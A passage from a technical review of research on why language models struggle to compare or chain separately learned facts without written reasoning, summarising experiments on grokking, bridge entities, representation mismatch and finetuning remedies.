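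The researchers then trained a three-layer transformer on prompts with five chains and followed how its method changed. In the first 400 or so training steps, it learned to guess among the five chain ends. It distinguished ends from bridges because a bridge appears twice, once in each role, and the two contributions cancel, much as the labels of middle items do in the ordering task. After about 800 steps, it suddenly began to answer correctly. The second layer found the bridge, and the third used it to find the end. This method uses one layer per hop, plus a first layer that links each name to the one before it.

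Allen-Zhu's largest models have 32 layers, so a shortage of layers can't explain why they fail at two hops. A more likely cause is that models get too little practice at this skill from ordinary text. Allen-Zhu recommends including simple two-hop examples early in pretraining, because new reasoning skills can be hard to add later. But Guo and colleagues added this one easily by finetuning Llama 2 on 1,000 prompts, each with one distracting chain. The model then gave the right answer a high probability even when a prompt had four. They tested it on the same kind of prompt, however, so it may have learned a narrower skill than Allen-Zhu has in mind.

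The newer large models that Detkov and colleagues tested made no mistakes on two-hop questions when the facts were in the prompt, so not all large models fail this way either.

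## Is it easier to compare two stored ages than to chain two stored comparisons?

Comparing two stored ages can be easier, because the question names both people, so a model can look up both ages at once. Small networks that learn ages and comparisons together succeed even on ages they have never compared. But models that learn the ages first and practise comparing them later often do badly unless they write the ages down.

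### Two look-ups side by side

A transformer processes all the words of a question in parallel, so the same layers can look up Ann's age at the word "Ann" and Cal's age at the word "Cal". Later layers then only have to compare two numbers.

To find the birth year of Ann's teacher, the model must first identify her as Mrs Holt. Results move only upwards through the layers, so the second look-up has to happen above the first. Each layer has its own weights, so the higher layers can't look up a fact that only the lower ones store. The model therefore needs another copy of Mrs Holt's birth year in the higher layers.

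Chaining stored comparisons step by step raises the same difficulty, but a model that compares stored positions in the order avoids it.

### Facts the network has never combined

Wang and colleagues trained small transformers from scratch on both kinds of task. For the comparison task, they invented 1,000 entities with 20 attributes each, such as age, and randomly gave each attribute one of 20 values, for a total of 20,000 facts. For the task of following a bridge entity, which they call composition, they linked each of 2,000 entities to 20 others through named relations, for a total of 40,000 facts.

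The networks learned all the facts but were trained to combine only some of them. Wang and colleagues set aside a random 10% of the comparison facts and 5% of the composition facts, and used none of them in combined training questions. In the main runs, they built an average of 7.2 combined training questions per remaining fact. They then tested the networks on new combined questions, some about the remaining facts and others about the set-aside facts.

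After about 14,000 steps, the composition network got over 99% of its training examples right, but it had never scored above 9.2% on new questions about familiar facts. After about 50 times as many steps, it got nearly all of these new questions right. Researchers call this delayed improvement grokking. On the set-aside facts, the network showed no improvement even after two million steps.

The comparison network also needed long training, but it then succeeded on familiar and set-aside facts alike.

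Wang and colleagues explain grokking by how much each solution has to store. With A facts and φ combined questions per fact, a network that memorises everything stores

A × (1 + φ)

items, or 8.2A in these runs. A network that combines facts stores at most 2A for composition, one copy for each step, and by the same reasoning only A for comparison. Memorising is faster to learn, but weight decay gradually favours the solution that stores less. This fits their composition experiments, in which the change came sooner with more combined questions per fact or stronger weight decay, while adding facts at the same ratio made no difference. With 18 combined questions per fact, the network reached 96.7% on new questions before it had finished fitting its training data. *Is Grokking Worthwhile?* (2026) also reports that models can do equally well without the long training if they get enough facts and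 combined examples.

### The two circuits

Wang and colleagues used two methods to find out how the trained networks reached their answers. The logit lens treats an internal state as if it were the final output and shows which token that state makes most likely. Causal tracing copies one internal state from a run on a slightly different question into the original run to see whether the answer changes.

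In composition, the look-ups happen in series. For a question given as "Ann, teacher, birth year", the steps are:

1. The layers up to layer 5 look up Ann's teacher and put "Mrs Holt" at the position of the word "teacher".
2. The words "birth year" wait at their own position.
3. Layers 5 to 8 combine the two, look up Mrs Holt's birth year and output it.

In comparison, the look-ups happen in parallel. For a question given as "age, Ann, Cal", the steps are:

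1. The layers up to layer 5 look up Ann's age at the position of "Ann" and Cal's age at the position of "Cal". What they find for Cal doesn't depend on Ann.
2. At the position of "age", the network prepares the three possible answers: younger, the same age and older.
3. Layers 5 to 8 compare the two ages and pick one of these answers.

This explains the results on the set-aside facts. In the composition task, training gives the upper layers a copy of a fact only if the fact was the second step of a combined question, and the set-aside facts never were. Wang and colleagues found that layer 5 still held the right bridge entity for these questions, so the network completed the first step and failed at the second. In the comparison task, the network looks up every fact in the lower layers, which store them all.

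Venuto and Venuto (2026), in *Implicit Reasoning in Transformers*, tested this explanation on a smaller composition task with 200 entities. They also showed the network every fact in a second format, where a placeholder moved the fact to the position it would have as the second step of a combined question. Accuracy on the set-aside facts rose from near zero to nearly perfect, but only if the familiar facts also appeared in the new format and training still included combined questions about them. An ordinary transformer, like one whose upper and lower layers share weights, can therefore compose facts it has never combined, but it needs help that comparison doesn't require.

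### Ages that the network has to infer

Wang and colleagues also made a harder version of the comparison task that comes closer to chaining. They removed the set-aside ages from training and instead showed the network about 3% of the possible comparisons between people whose ages it had learned and people whose ages were missing. In the test, the network had to compare two people with missing ages, and each answer took four facts to prove. For example, Ann is older than Cal because Ann is older than Pat, Pat is 12, Quinn is 9, and Quinn is older than Cal.

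The network got 99.3% of these questions right, while guessing would get 33.3%. It used the same parallel circuit as before. It could also output most of the missing ages when prompted, although training had never required this. So it seems to have computed an age for each person during training and then compared the ages, instead of searching for a chain at question time.

The missing ages may have been easier to work out than the four-fact proofs suggest. Each person whose age was missing appeared in about 54 comparisons with people whose ages were given. With 20 equally likely values, the chance that at least one of these comparisons was a tie, which reveals the missing age, is 1 − 0.95⁵⁴, or about 94%. The experiment shows that training can turn comparisons into stored values, but the network had much more information than six facts about neighbours.

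Wang and colleagues gave the same problems to GPT-4 Turbo and Gemini 1.5 Pro, with thousands of facts in the prompt, and neither scored above 37.3%. When Gemini reasoned step by step, it usually concluded that the question had no answer. Both models are now several generations old.

### Models that have to write the values down

An earlier part of *Physics of Language Models*, by Zeyuan Allen-Zhu and Yuanzhi Li, reaches nearly the opposite conclusion about comparison. They pretrained models on invented biographies of 100,000 people, with five wordings per person. The models could give almost everyone's birth date and 98% of people's university majors.

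Next, Allen-Zhu and Li finetuned the models with LoRA to compare people, training on up to half of the population and testing on the other half. In one task, the models judged whether one person's birth month came later in the year than another's. In the other, they judged whose major was luckier, based on invented "luckiness" scores for 100 majors. Some models trained only on questions and answers. Others also saw examples that stated the two values before the answer, such as "October; September. No."

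| Comparison | People used in finetuning | Guessing | Never writes the values | Writes them in some training, not in the test | Writes them in training and in the test |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Birth month | 10,000 | 54% | 65% | 67% | 88% |
| Birth month | 50,000 | 54% | 86% | 87% | 99% |
| Major | 50,000 | 51% | 54% | 55% | 99.6% |
| Major, with a larger model and 5 million biographies | 2.5 million | 51% | 70% | 73% | 94% |

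Writing the values helped a great deal, but only if the model also wrote them in the test. Once the models had written down the majors, they compared them almost perfectly, so learning the order of the majors can't have been the main obstacle.

Allen-Zhu and Li say that models rank majors barely better than guessing, even with 2.5 million training samples. But their results for that experiment are 70% to 73%, and only the task of subtracting one luckiness score from another stayed near chance. The evidence therefore shows that these models learn to compare stored values very slowly, not that they can't learn to.

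The models had similar trouble with a single person, so having to look up two people isn't the cause. After finetuning on 50,000 people, a model could state the exact luckiness score of a new person's major 92% of the time. When asked for the remainder after dividing that score by five, it was right only 32% of the time, while guessing would be right 20% of the time. A model seems to easily learn to output a new label for a stored value, but to struggle when it must calculate with the value before answering.

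One possible reason is that pretraining teaches the model only to produce the major as its next word. The major can then emerge as late as the last layer, which leaves no layers for the calculation. Writing the major down first lets the model use all its layers for the calculation. Allen-Zhu and Li did not examine the models' internal computations to test this explanation.

### Which difference in set-up matters?

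Comparison worked in one set of experiments and mostly failed in the other, but the set-ups differed in several ways.

| | Wang and colleagues | Allen-Zhu and Li |
|---|---|---|
| Form of the facts | Short triples, with one token per name | Biographies in English, with full names |
| Possible values | 20 | 12 months or 100 majors |
| When comparisons begin | Together with the facts | After pretraining on the facts |
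| Length of training | Far beyond the point of fit | 50,000 finetuning steps |
| New in the test | Particular facts | People who have never appeared in a question |
| Form of the question | Attribute first, then the two names | First name before the attribute |

The most likely explanation is when the comparisons appear in training. If a network learns facts and comparisons together, it helps to have each value available in a middle layer, where later layers can use it. A model trained only on biographies gets no such benefit, and finetuning must then change how it retrieves facts it has already stored. LoRA may limit that change, but Allen-Zhu and Li report that full finetuning did even worse.

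Allen-Zhu and Li's experiments on plain recall also suggest that it matters when models see the questions. When each person had only one biography, models finetuned on questions after learning the biographies correctly answered 9.7% of questions about new people. Models that saw questions and biographies together answered over 85%. They don't report the same test for comparisons, which would be the most direct way to settle the disagreement.

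The amount of practice clearly matters too, since accuracy on birth months rose from 54% with 2,500 people to 86% with 50,000. What the tests held back may also matter. Wang and colleagues held back facts at random, so an entity with 20 attributes was missing only about two. Their network had already compared the same entity on most of its other attributes, whereas Allen-Zhu and Li's models had never answered a question about the people in the test.

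The order of the words probably matters less. When the attribute comes first, the network can look it up as soon as it reads each name. In "Did Anya major in a field luckier than Sabrina", the network reads "Anya" before the words that show what the question is about. But the finetuned models were trained on the same kind of question thousands of times, so they could have learned to predict what was coming.

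In *Grokking in the Wild*, Abramov, Steinbauer and Kasneci (2025) trained small transformers from scratch on facts from a Wikipedia-based question set, plus facts and questions generated by a language model. When the facts were short triples such as "Louvre Museum, country, France", the network correctly answered 96% of questions about whether two places were in the same country, using facts it had not practised combining. It got 7% right on composition. When the facts were full paragraphs instead, comparison on facts it had not practised combining improved only modestly.

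The 96% may overstate the network's ability. Names such as "Paris Louvre Museum" contain the city, so the network could have learned the country from other places in Paris it had already compared. Even so, the gap between comparison and composition matches the one Wang and colleagues found.

### Large models that know both dates

Large models trained on ordinary text can also fail to compare stored values. The 2025 conference version of *Physics of Language Models* reports a test of GPT-4 on 4,779 people from Wikipedia. GPT-4 could state their birth dates 99% of the time, but when it had to say immediately which of two people was born earlier, it was right for 81.6% of all pairs. Accuracy fell to 71.1% for people born between 1900 and 1950, and to 52.3% for those born between 1900 and 1910, about what guessing would give.

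Allen-Zhu and Li suggest that these differences reflect how many relevant examples were in GPT-4's training data. A distance effect is a simpler explanation. Two dates picked at random from a ten-year period are on average a little over three years apart, compared with almost 17 years for a fifty-year period. If GPT-4 compared rough estimates of when each person lived instead of the exact dates, it would do well on distant pairs and fail on close ones.

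The results of Lehmann and colleagues fit this account. Larger models' direct comparisons were more likely to agree with their own numbers when those numbers were far apart. The smallest models showed almost no such pattern. Mistral-7B and Llama3-8B gave more accurate numbers than some much bigger models but did worse when asked to compare the items directly, so having accurate numbers wasn't enough.

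Letting Qwen3 models reason in writing raised their accuracy by five to nine percentage points, much less than in the biography experiments. In many of the examples Lehmann and colleagues read, the model seemed to choose an answer first and then produce numbers to support it. Written values help most when the model has learned to base its answer on them, as Allen-Zhu and Li's finetuned models had.

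### Checking that the model knows each fact

A wrong comparison shows a failure to combine facts only if the model knew both facts. In *Composition Collapse*, Yu, Xing and colleagues (2026) count a question such as "Which came first, the telephone or flight?" only if the model correctly answers questions about each event in several wordings, not just one. The model must also answer each part of the main question correctly on its own. They then measure how often it still gets the main question wrong.

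The experiments used historical events and tested open models with 7 to 13 billion parameters. In the main benchmark, the questions about two events used pairs more than 50 years apart. A separate test had 360 short questions built from facts that several of the models knew reliably.

| Model | Correct on single facts | Wrong on two distant events | Wrong on 360 short questions |
|---|---|---|---|
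| Qwen3-8B | 88% | 0 of 17 | 0 (0%) |
| Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct | 90% | 3 of 25 | 39 (11%) |
| DeepHermes-3-8B | 88% | 9 of 19 | 59 (16%) |

Yu and colleagues emphasise the 47-point gap between Qwen3 and DeepHermes on distant events because the two models know the facts about equally well. But that gap was measured on only 36 questions. In the larger test, the gap is 16 points, which is still far too large to be chance. The models differ in both training and underlying design, so the comparison can't show which of these causes the gap.

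Qwen3 did much worse on longer questions, failing 13 of the 14 that asked it to put four events in order. Four events have 24 possible orders, so this failure rate isn't comparable to the rate for choosing between two events. When Yu and colleagues let Qwen3 reason at length before answering, its failure rate on ordering questions fell to 4%.

The standard prompt allowed one to four sentences of reasoning, so these tests don't measure latent reasoning. Yu and colleagues compared prompts on 122 questions, mostly about more than two events, for which Qwen2.5 had stored the facts. It got 26.2% right with the short reasoning and 19.7% when told to give only the answer. Most of this gap arose because the model declined to answer more often without the reasoning (25.4% of questions, compared with 3.3%). Among the questions it did answer, it was right about 27% of the time with the reasoning and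 26% without.

The grading probably exaggerates the failures. Another language model, Gemini 2.5 Flash, graded the answers. In a check of 225 answers, it accepted only 57% of those a human judged correct. The share was 24% for Qwen2.5 and 72% for DeepHermes, so grading errors could also distort comparisons between models. But the check deliberately included many difficult cases, so the error rate on ordinary answers may be lower.

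Yu and colleagues also report that Qwen2.5 failed on 88.9% of questions even with all the facts in the prompt, which they take as evidence that recall isn't the main problem. But their numbers are inconsistent. The results for the separate tasks add up to 28 failures in 36 questions, or 78%. In one task, the model reportedly failed on 11 of the 12 questions for which it knew the facts, yet its overall accuracy of 97% on 33 questions means it made only one mistake.

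Yu and colleagues trained Qwen2.5 with reinforcement learning, rewarding correct final answers. Training on questions about two and four events reduced its failure rate on four-event questions from 70% to 25%. However, the training set had 120 questions, the same number as the benchmark has for those lengths, so the test probably reused training questions. On six-event questions, which were not in the training set, the failure rate fell only from 79% to 60%.

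## Why do models fail to link two facts learned separately?

Finetuning rewards a model for stating a new fact, whether or not the model stores it in a form, or at a depth in the network, that the next look-up can use. Most explanations start from this mismatch but disagree about where the fault is. Nearly all the evidence comes from questions that connect two facts through a bridge entity, such as the teacher in "What year was Ann's teacher born?", so only part of it applies to age comparisons.

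### Invented couples

Balesni and colleagues report the clearest failure. They invented 693 couples and taught language models two facts about each, for example that Russ's spouse is Hay and that Hay was born in a city called Showing. They then asked the models where Russ's spouse was born.

For 450 of the couples, the training data also included the combined question and its answer, both with and without written reasoning, so that the models could learn to answer such questions. For the other 243, the data included only the individual facts, in separate documents. Balesni and colleagues finetuned Llama 3 8B, Qwen 2.5 7B, GPT-4o mini and GPT-4o on the resulting 68,580 question-answer pairs, which included thirty wordings of each item.

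All four models could then recall the separate facts, and they did well on combined questions about the 243 couples when they wrote out their reasoning. So they had learned the facts and could interpret the questions, but they did no better than chance when they had to answer immediately.

Accuracy alone might not show some progress. If training had raised the probability of the right city from 1 in 200 to 1 in 20, the model would still usually name another city. Balesni and colleagues therefore compared the loss on the right answers with the loss on answers shuffled among the questions. The two losses were nearly identical throughout training for Llama and Qwen. When asked about Russ's spouse, the models gave Showing, the right city, no higher probability than a city from another couple.

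Llama did answer some combined questions when the prompt contained the facts, mixed with those of ten other couples. It also had some success when each couple's two facts appeared in the same training document, but this is weak evidence that it combined them. As Balesni and colleagues point out, if Russ, Hay and Showing always appear in the same text, the model can learn to predict Showing directly from Russ.

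### Why they dropped "The Two-Hop Curse"

The first version of the paper, from November 2024, was titled *The Two-Hop Curse*, after the reversal curse. It conjectured that language models have no general ability to combine separately learned facts without writing out their reasoning. Balesni and colleagues later added a notice that recent research had produced contradictory evidence, and advised readers to wait for a revision. The revised paper has a more cautious title and a new experiment in which the models sometimes succeed.

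Balesni and colleagues tested whether a model could combine an invented fact with a real one. They finetuned Llama 3 8B on 17 sets of about twenty facts that linked fictional people to real things, such as that Nadia Hassan-Virtanen's favourite programming language is Scala. They then asked, for example, who created her favourite language. To answer, the model had to use what it had learned in pretraining about who created Scala.

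Llama recalled over 99% of the invented facts and about 65% of the real ones. Without writing any reasoning, it correctly answered roughly 20% of the questions that required combining two facts. It would have scored about 65% if it had combined every pair of facts it knew, so it achieved a little under a third of the possible score. This is unreliable but clearly above chance, so Llama does not have a general inability to combine facts learned separately.

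Balesni and colleagues don't know why real facts help. In preliminary tests, differences in learning rate, length of training and number of wordings did not explain the gap. One obvious difference is that Scala appears in many texts and roles, while Hay appears in only two facts. A good explanation of the failure should also account for why this difference matters.

### Does the bridge arrive too late?

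An early explanation was that models retrieve the first fact too late to look up the second. *Hopping Too Late* (Biran, Gottesman et al., 2024) studied questions about real facts, such as who the spouse of the performer of "Imagine" is. The model has to get from the song to John Lennon, then from Lennon to Yoko Ono. If it identifies Lennon only in a late layer, the computation may already have passed the layers that store facts about him.

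Biran and colleagues built 82,020 questions from Wikidata, a public database of facts, and tested six Llama and Pythia models. They removed questions that a model could still answer with a key part missing, such as the song's title or the word "performer" in a question about a song's performer. Yang and colleagues used a stricter filter that also excluded questions whose subject and answer had appeared in the same document.

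A method called Patchscopes can show where Lennon first appears. It copies an internal state from the question into another prompt, which leads the model to describe whatever that state represents. If the model describes John Lennon, the state must contain information about him. Patchscopes found the bridge at the end of the phrase that describes it in 41% to 78% of cases, mostly in the early layers. The final answer appeared later, at the last word of the question.

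Biran and colleagues report that the bridge generally appeared later when the model failed. In Llama 3 8B, it first appeared at layer 11.9 on average in failures and 8.9 in successes. But in two of the six models, Llama 2 13B and Pythia 6.9B, it appeared slightly earlier in failures, so timing can't be the whole explanation.

They also tried giving the model more layers to work with. In back-patching, they copied a state from a later layer into an earlier one on the same question and let the calculation continue from there. For 32% to 66% of the failures, depending on the model and the word they patched, at least one choice of layers produced the right answer. This probably overstates the effect, because a model with 32 layers has 496 such choices and some of the successes may be luck.

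There is better evidence that the model must identify the bridge entity before its late layers. Shi (2026), in *Write Facts the Way Models Read Them*, took questions that describe the bridge without naming it and replaced the internal state at the end of the description with the model's own state for the named entity. Doing this in early and middle layers raised accuracy from 3–6% to 20–26%, compared with 22–34% when the question named the entity. Replacing the state in late layers did not help.

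A deadline explains how a model can know both facts and still fail. It explains why the model does better with Scala than with Hay only if finetuning also makes a new bridge arrive later or in a form the next step can't use.

### One entity in two forms

Balesni and colleagues suspect that models fail because the name linking the two facts is an output in one and an input in the other. When a model learns that Russ's spouse is Hay, it learns to produce the name "Hay". When it learns where Hay was born, it receives the name as input. Training doesn't require the internal state that leads to the output "Hay" to resemble the state that follows from reading "Hay". Having the model write the name down solves the problem, because it then reads the name as input.

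In *Why Knowing Both Hops Is Not Enough*, Zhang, Wang and colleagues (2026) studied this in an eight-layer transformer trained from scratch on arbitrary symbols. As in the composition experiment by Wang and colleagues, the network learned each individual fact but was trained to combine only some of them. Zhang and colleagues grouped the test questions by which of the two facts the network had been trained to combine. In the teacher example, "Ann's teacher is Mrs Holt" is the fact that leads to the bridge, and Mrs Holt's birth year is the fact about the bridge.

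| Practised the fact that leads to the bridge | Practised the fact about the bridge | Accuracy on new combined questions |
|---|---|---|
| Yes | Yes | Perfect after long training |
| No | Yes | Improved later, but only partly |
| Yes | No | Near chance throughout |
| No | No | Near chance throughout |

The network needed to have practised combining the fact about the bridge, but not the other fact. To find out why, Zhang and colleagues replaced the network's internal state for the bridge with its state for the same entity when reached through a different fact. Early in training, this usually made a right answer wrong. Later it usually didn't, and the change coincided with the improvement on new questions. The network had learned to represent an entity in much the same way whichever fact led to it, even for facts it had never practised combining.

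So the first step worked and the second failed, as in the network of Wang and colleagues. Zhang and colleagues argue that training on single facts never teaches the upper layers to look anything up. For a single-fact question such as "When was Mrs Holt born?", the lower layers have retrieved the year by layer 5, and the upper layers only have to pass it on. For these questions, a linear formula predicted the final layer's state almost perfectly from that of layer 5. The formula fitted less well for combined questions, because the upper layers had to do more than pass on an answer.

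The researchers then gave the upper layers extra training on the facts the network had not practised combining, using internal states as input instead of words. This training contained no combined questions, yet accuracy on the questions the network had been failing rose substantially, which is good evidence for the explanation, at least in this small network. *Examining Two Hop Reasoning Through Information Content Scaling* also supports it. The way the number of two-hop questions a transformer can learn grows with its size suggests that it has to store each fact twice to answer directly, but not when it writes out the intermediate step.

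A different remedy, from *Unveiling the Mechanisms of Multi-Hop Reasoning in Transformers via Identity Bridge* (2025), is to add a trivial task to the training data in which each bridge token leads to itself. In synthetic settings, this was enough for the network to combine facts it had never practised combining. The task presumably forces the network to connect the form of the bridge token it reads with the form it produces.

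Balesni and colleagues tried to correct the form in which Llama represents the bridge, but failed. They added a penalty that pushed an internal state towards the bridge's name, either as the model would output it or as it would receive it. The penalty fell to zero on the training questions but stayed near chance level on the test questions, so the models never formed the intended state there. The failure therefore doesn't count against the mismatch explanation.

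Shi used a different target: the model's internal state after reading the entity's name in a neutral sentence ("This is about Japan"). On the questions about fictional people and real things, ordinary finetuning of Llama 3 8B scored 17%, the penalties of Balesni and colleagues scored 17% and 22%, and Shi's method scored 49%. When the question named the real thing directly, the model got 67% right. The form of the bridge therefore accounts for much of the failure when the other fact comes from pretraining. It may matter less when both facts are new, because a model that has learned only two facts about Hay may have no good internal state for Hay to use as the target.

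### People the model has never combined

Karmim, Martí and colleagues (2026) attribute the failure to pretraining in *Multi-Hop Knowledge Composition is Bound by Pretraining Exposure*. They trained small models from scratch on the biographies of 100,000 invented people, each with six attributes, one friend and one enemy. For some people, the exposed group, the pretraining text also included statements that combined two facts, such as when a person's friend was born. The held-out group appeared only in ordinary biographies, and its members had friends and enemies only within the group.

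The researchers then finetuned the models on questions about three-quarters of the exposed group and tested them on the remaining quarter and on the held-out group. In the next table, the first four rows are for GPT-2 Small (124 million parameters), and the last is for a Llama-style model of similar size.

| Combined statements in pretraining | Two facts, exposed people | Two facts, held-out people | Single facts, held-out people |
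|---|---|---|---|
| Sentences that name the friend | 2% | 2% | 89% |
| Sentences that don't name the friend | 54% | 1% | 75% |
| Database-style entries that don't name the friend | 71% | 1% | 40% |
| Sentences and entries, with and without the name | 76% | 1% | 82% |
| Database-style entries that don't name the friend (Llama design) | 77% | 1% | 99% |

In the last row, the model recalled 99% of single facts about the held-out group but combined almost none of them, so forgetting can't explain that group's scores. All nine ways of adding combined statements gave the same result. In tests without the added statements, a model with 774 million parameters failed as badly as one with 124 million.

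It is less clear what the exposed group learned. The combined statements seem to have given the models the answers to many of the test questions in different wording. A model that has read when Zinedine's friend was born can recall that date without identifying the friend. This would also explain why statements that name the friend did not help on their own. They teach a link from the friend's name to the date, but the test question leaves the name out. Karmim and colleagues suggest that the models learned associations for particular people instead of a general method.

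Karmim and colleagues conclude that exposure to combined statements in pretraining is necessary. This broad claim conflicts with the results of Balesni and colleagues, in which Llama answered some combined questions about people, such as Nadia Hassan-Virtanen, who did not appear in any pretraining text. The table from Zhang and colleagues suggests a narrower claim: the exposure is necessary for the fact about the bridge but not for the fact leading to it. Karmim and colleagues could not test the two facts separately, because everyone in the held-out group had only held-out friends and enemies.

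The narrower claim fits the invented couples too. The models had trained on combined questions about 450 couples, but never on any that used the birthplaces of the other 243 spouses. The claim may also explain why real facts help, since pretraining text probably uses facts about Scala or Finland in many combinations. No one can check this for a model whose training data are secret, and a success rate of about 20% suggests that many real facts have not appeared in enough combinations either.

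### Knowing a fact without using it

Dai, Rao and colleagues (2026), in *Towards Mechanistically Understanding Why Memorized Knowledge Fails to Generalize*, studied what happens inside a model between learning a fact and being able to use it. They finetuned six Qwen and Llama models on biomedical and academic facts the models did not already know. The models memorised at least 97% of these facts but, without help, correctly answered between 5% and 18% of the questions that chained two facts.

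Dai and colleagues then copied the internal state of the entity in the question from one layer to another, much as Biran and colleagues had done, but they tested every pair of layers after each pass through the training data. Copying rarely helped before the model had memorised a fact. Once it had, it still failed on its own, but copying from certain layers into the middle of the network produced the right answer, so the knowledge was present but in the wrong layers.

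As training continued, more pairs of layers worked. In the researchers' successful example, this spread until the model no longer needed any copying, but in the failed one it stopped before that point. They attribute the failure to the loss, which is already close to zero once the model has memorised the fact, so the weights have little reason to change further.

With the most effective layers, copying raised accuracy on chained questions by a factor of 2.2 to 6.2, to between 18% and 54%. Dai and colleagues call this an upper bound because finding the best layers requires knowing the right answers. In Qwen2.5-1.5B, copying the state from an unrelated fact raised accuracy from 8% to 15%, while copying the right state raised it to 44%, so luck and the disturbance from copying any state explain only a small part of the effect.

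The most useful states came from both early and late layers, and both kinds worked when moved to the middle. If an early state can help after skipping several layers, the information about the bridge was available in time, but not in a form the middle layers could use. Late arrival alone therefore doesn't explain the failure.

Some of the failures may come from ambiguous questions, though. One training question, "Which gene or protein is expressed in embryo?", has a single accepted answer, although very many genes are expressed there. A model with real biological knowledge has good reason to consider others when it reasons from this fact. That may be why written reasoning raised the Qwen models' accuracy only to between 13% and 39%, far below what the results for the invented couples would suggest.

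The models did much better on questions about what two entities have in common, such as which protein carries two particular drugs. They got 77% to 98% of these right. But they had already learned that protein as the answer to a separate question about each drug, so they could answer by repeating it. The high scores therefore don't show that the models compared the proteins that carry each drug.

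Shi tested a similar explanation by changing facts that the models already knew. A model finetuned on the statement that a person is now a citizen of Japan gives the new citizenship when asked. But when asked for the head of state of that person's country, it often names the wrong person or just answers "Japan". Three models with 7 to 8 billion parameters answered about 30% of such questions correctly after ordinary finetuning, compared with 51% to 54% for the same chains with their original facts.

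Finetuning hardly changed Qwen2.5-7B's internal state at the end of "the country she is a citizen of". This state was closer to the new country than to the old one in 23% of questions before finetuning and 38% after, even though the finetuned model could name the new country. When Shi replaced this state in the middle layers with the model's normal state for the new country, accuracy rose from 21–28% to 35–55%. Using the state for the old country or an unrelated one never gave more than 20%. This is the strongest causal evidence that a finetuned model can still be able to take the next step but fail because that step gets the wrong input.

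Dai and colleagues based a training method on their diagnosis. It pulls the entity's state in a middle layer towards its state in a later layer. In their tests, the method nearly doubled accuracy on chained questions in two Qwen models and raised it by about a fifth in two Llama models. In Shi's tests, the method did worse than ordinary finetuning on all three models and damaged much of their other knowledge. The tasks differ, since Dai and colleagues added new facts and Shi replaced old ones, but the conflicting results suggest that moving a representation to the right layer isn't enough if its form is still wrong.

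### A city located from its distances

Models can sometimes combine facts from many separate documents, so separation alone does not explain why they fail to link two facts. In *Connecting the Dots*, Treutlein, Choi and colleagues (2024) finetuned language models on the distances between various known cities and a city identified only by a code. No single distance reveals which city it is. The models could sometimes say that the city was Paris and use this to answer other questions about it, without writing any reasoning and with none of the distances in the prompt.

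Models also inferred other kinds of hidden information. Models trained only on the results of individual coin flips could report whether the coin was biased, and models trained on a function's inputs and outputs could describe the function. But the ability was unreliable, especially in smaller models and when the hidden structure was complicated.

Models probably do better with the distances than with the invented couples because every distance is about the same city. Each training step can adjust the model's representation of that city's code until it resembles the representation of Paris, so the model has only one thing to look up when it is asked the question. Russ and Hay have separate representations, and nothing in the training adds Hay's birthplace to the one for Russ. The distances also connect the code to places the model knows well, which fits the finding that models combine two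 facts more easily when one is real.

### When association passes for inference

*Generalization or Hallucination?* (Huang, Zhu and colleagues, 2025) offers a theory of another case in which models go beyond the facts they were taught. If a model learns that several people live in Paris and speak French, and then learns only that Raul lives in Paris, it will tend to say that Raul speaks French. This answer seems to require two steps, from Raul to Paris and from Paris to French, but Huang and colleagues show that a single-layer network can learn to give it.

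Huang and colleagues trained five language models, with 7 to 9 billion parameters, on where everyone in a list of fictitious people lived, but on the languages of only a fifth of them. For the others, all five models ranked the right language first almost every time. The researchers repeated the experiment with arbitrary pairings, such as people who live in one place and use a particular programming language. The models usually learned these too, though less well. The same process therefore produces both sound and false inferences, depending on whether the pairing in the training data reflects a real connection.

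The theory explains this by the kind of solution that training prefers. Take one person for whom the model has learned both the city and the language, and four for whom it has learned only the city. A simplified table of the network's outputs has a column for each person:

city: 1, 1, 1, 1, 1

language: 1, x, x, x, x

The training examples don't determine x. If the network stores the table as one matrix, training favours the smallest Frobenius norm, which is the square root of the sum of the squared entries. The squared norm is 6 + 4x², which is smallest when x is zero, so the model learns nothing about the other four people's language.

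Transformers usually store the table as a product of two matrices. Training then favours a small nuclear norm, which is low when a few shared patterns can describe the whole table. Its square is

6 + 4x² + 4|1 − x|,

which is smallest at x = ½. The network now leans towards French for everyone, although no training example told it to. This agrees with the theorem of Huang and colleagues, which guarantees a margin of at least √(m₁/m₂), up to a maximum of 1, where m₁ people come with both facts and m₂ with only the city. Here that is √(1/4), or ½.

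The guarantee disappears when m₁ = 0, as it did for the invented couples, because no one else was married to Hay and the model had no other example linking Hay's spouse to Showing. With a real bridge such as Finland, pretraining text mentions many people together with the country and with facts about it, so a model might treat a fictional person from Finland like all the others. Some of the success with real facts could come from this association, without a separate look-up of the bridge. However, Huang and colleagues proved their theorem only for a simplified one-layer network and did not test it on these questions.

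### Which explanations apply to comparisons?

The explanations that the bridge arrives too late and that the upper layers lack their own copy of the facts about Bea apply only to a model that tries to chain the comparisons when it answers. A model that compares positions on a rank line needs no bridge. Chaining would be even harder here than with Ann's teacher, because the question "Is Ann older than Cal?" contains no word like "teacher" that points to the person in between.

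Some small networks recovered a whole order from neighbouring pairs alone, so the need for exposure to combined questions doesn't apply well to chained comparisons either. The exception is the network that Geerts and colleagues trained to read the pairs from the prompt. It needed other training before it could compare the middle items.

The mismatch between forms closely resembles one in a network that gives Kennedy one score as the first name in a comparison and a different score as the second. Training the network on every comparison in both directions connects the two scores, much as the identity task connects the two forms of a bridge entity.

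The gap between knowing a fact and using it applies most directly to chained comparisons. Once a model has memorised the six answers about Ann and the others, the training loss does little to make it arrange the seven people in order. Even if it learns their positions, these have to be available at the point in the network where the comparison happens. Allen-Zhu and Li's models could state a person's major but struggled to calculate with it, which is the same kind of failure even though the task had no bridge entity to link two facts.

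The theory of Huang and colleagues also has a counterpart, since the rank line depends on training preferring some solutions over others. But their particular preference doesn't produce an order by itself. Suppose a network stored the comparisons of four people, Ann to Dee, in a single table, with a positive entry where the first person is older and the opposite entry where the names are swapped. If training fixes the entries for neighbours at 1, these are three ways to complete the table:

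| Completed table | Ann–Cal and Bea–Dee | Ann–Dee | Nuclear norm |
|---|---|---|---|
| A loop | 0 | −1 | 4.00 |
| Taught facts only | 0 | 0 | 4.47 |
| The true order, equally spaced | 2 | 3 | 8.94 |

The loop has the smallest nuclear norm of all completions, and it makes Dee older than Ann. A network that treats each pair as an entry in a table could therefore share patterns between facts and still reach the wrong conclusion. The rank line appears when the network gives each person their own score, because differences between scores can't form a loop.

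## Which tests tell the explanations apart?

Telling the explanations apart requires testing the same model on several kinds of question, because a single score can fit more than one explanation. A distance effect fits both a rank line and the end-item rule, and chance performance on a chained question can come from a failure to chain or a failure to reverse.

### What each account predicts

The table assumes that the model knows the taught facts and uses one method throughout.

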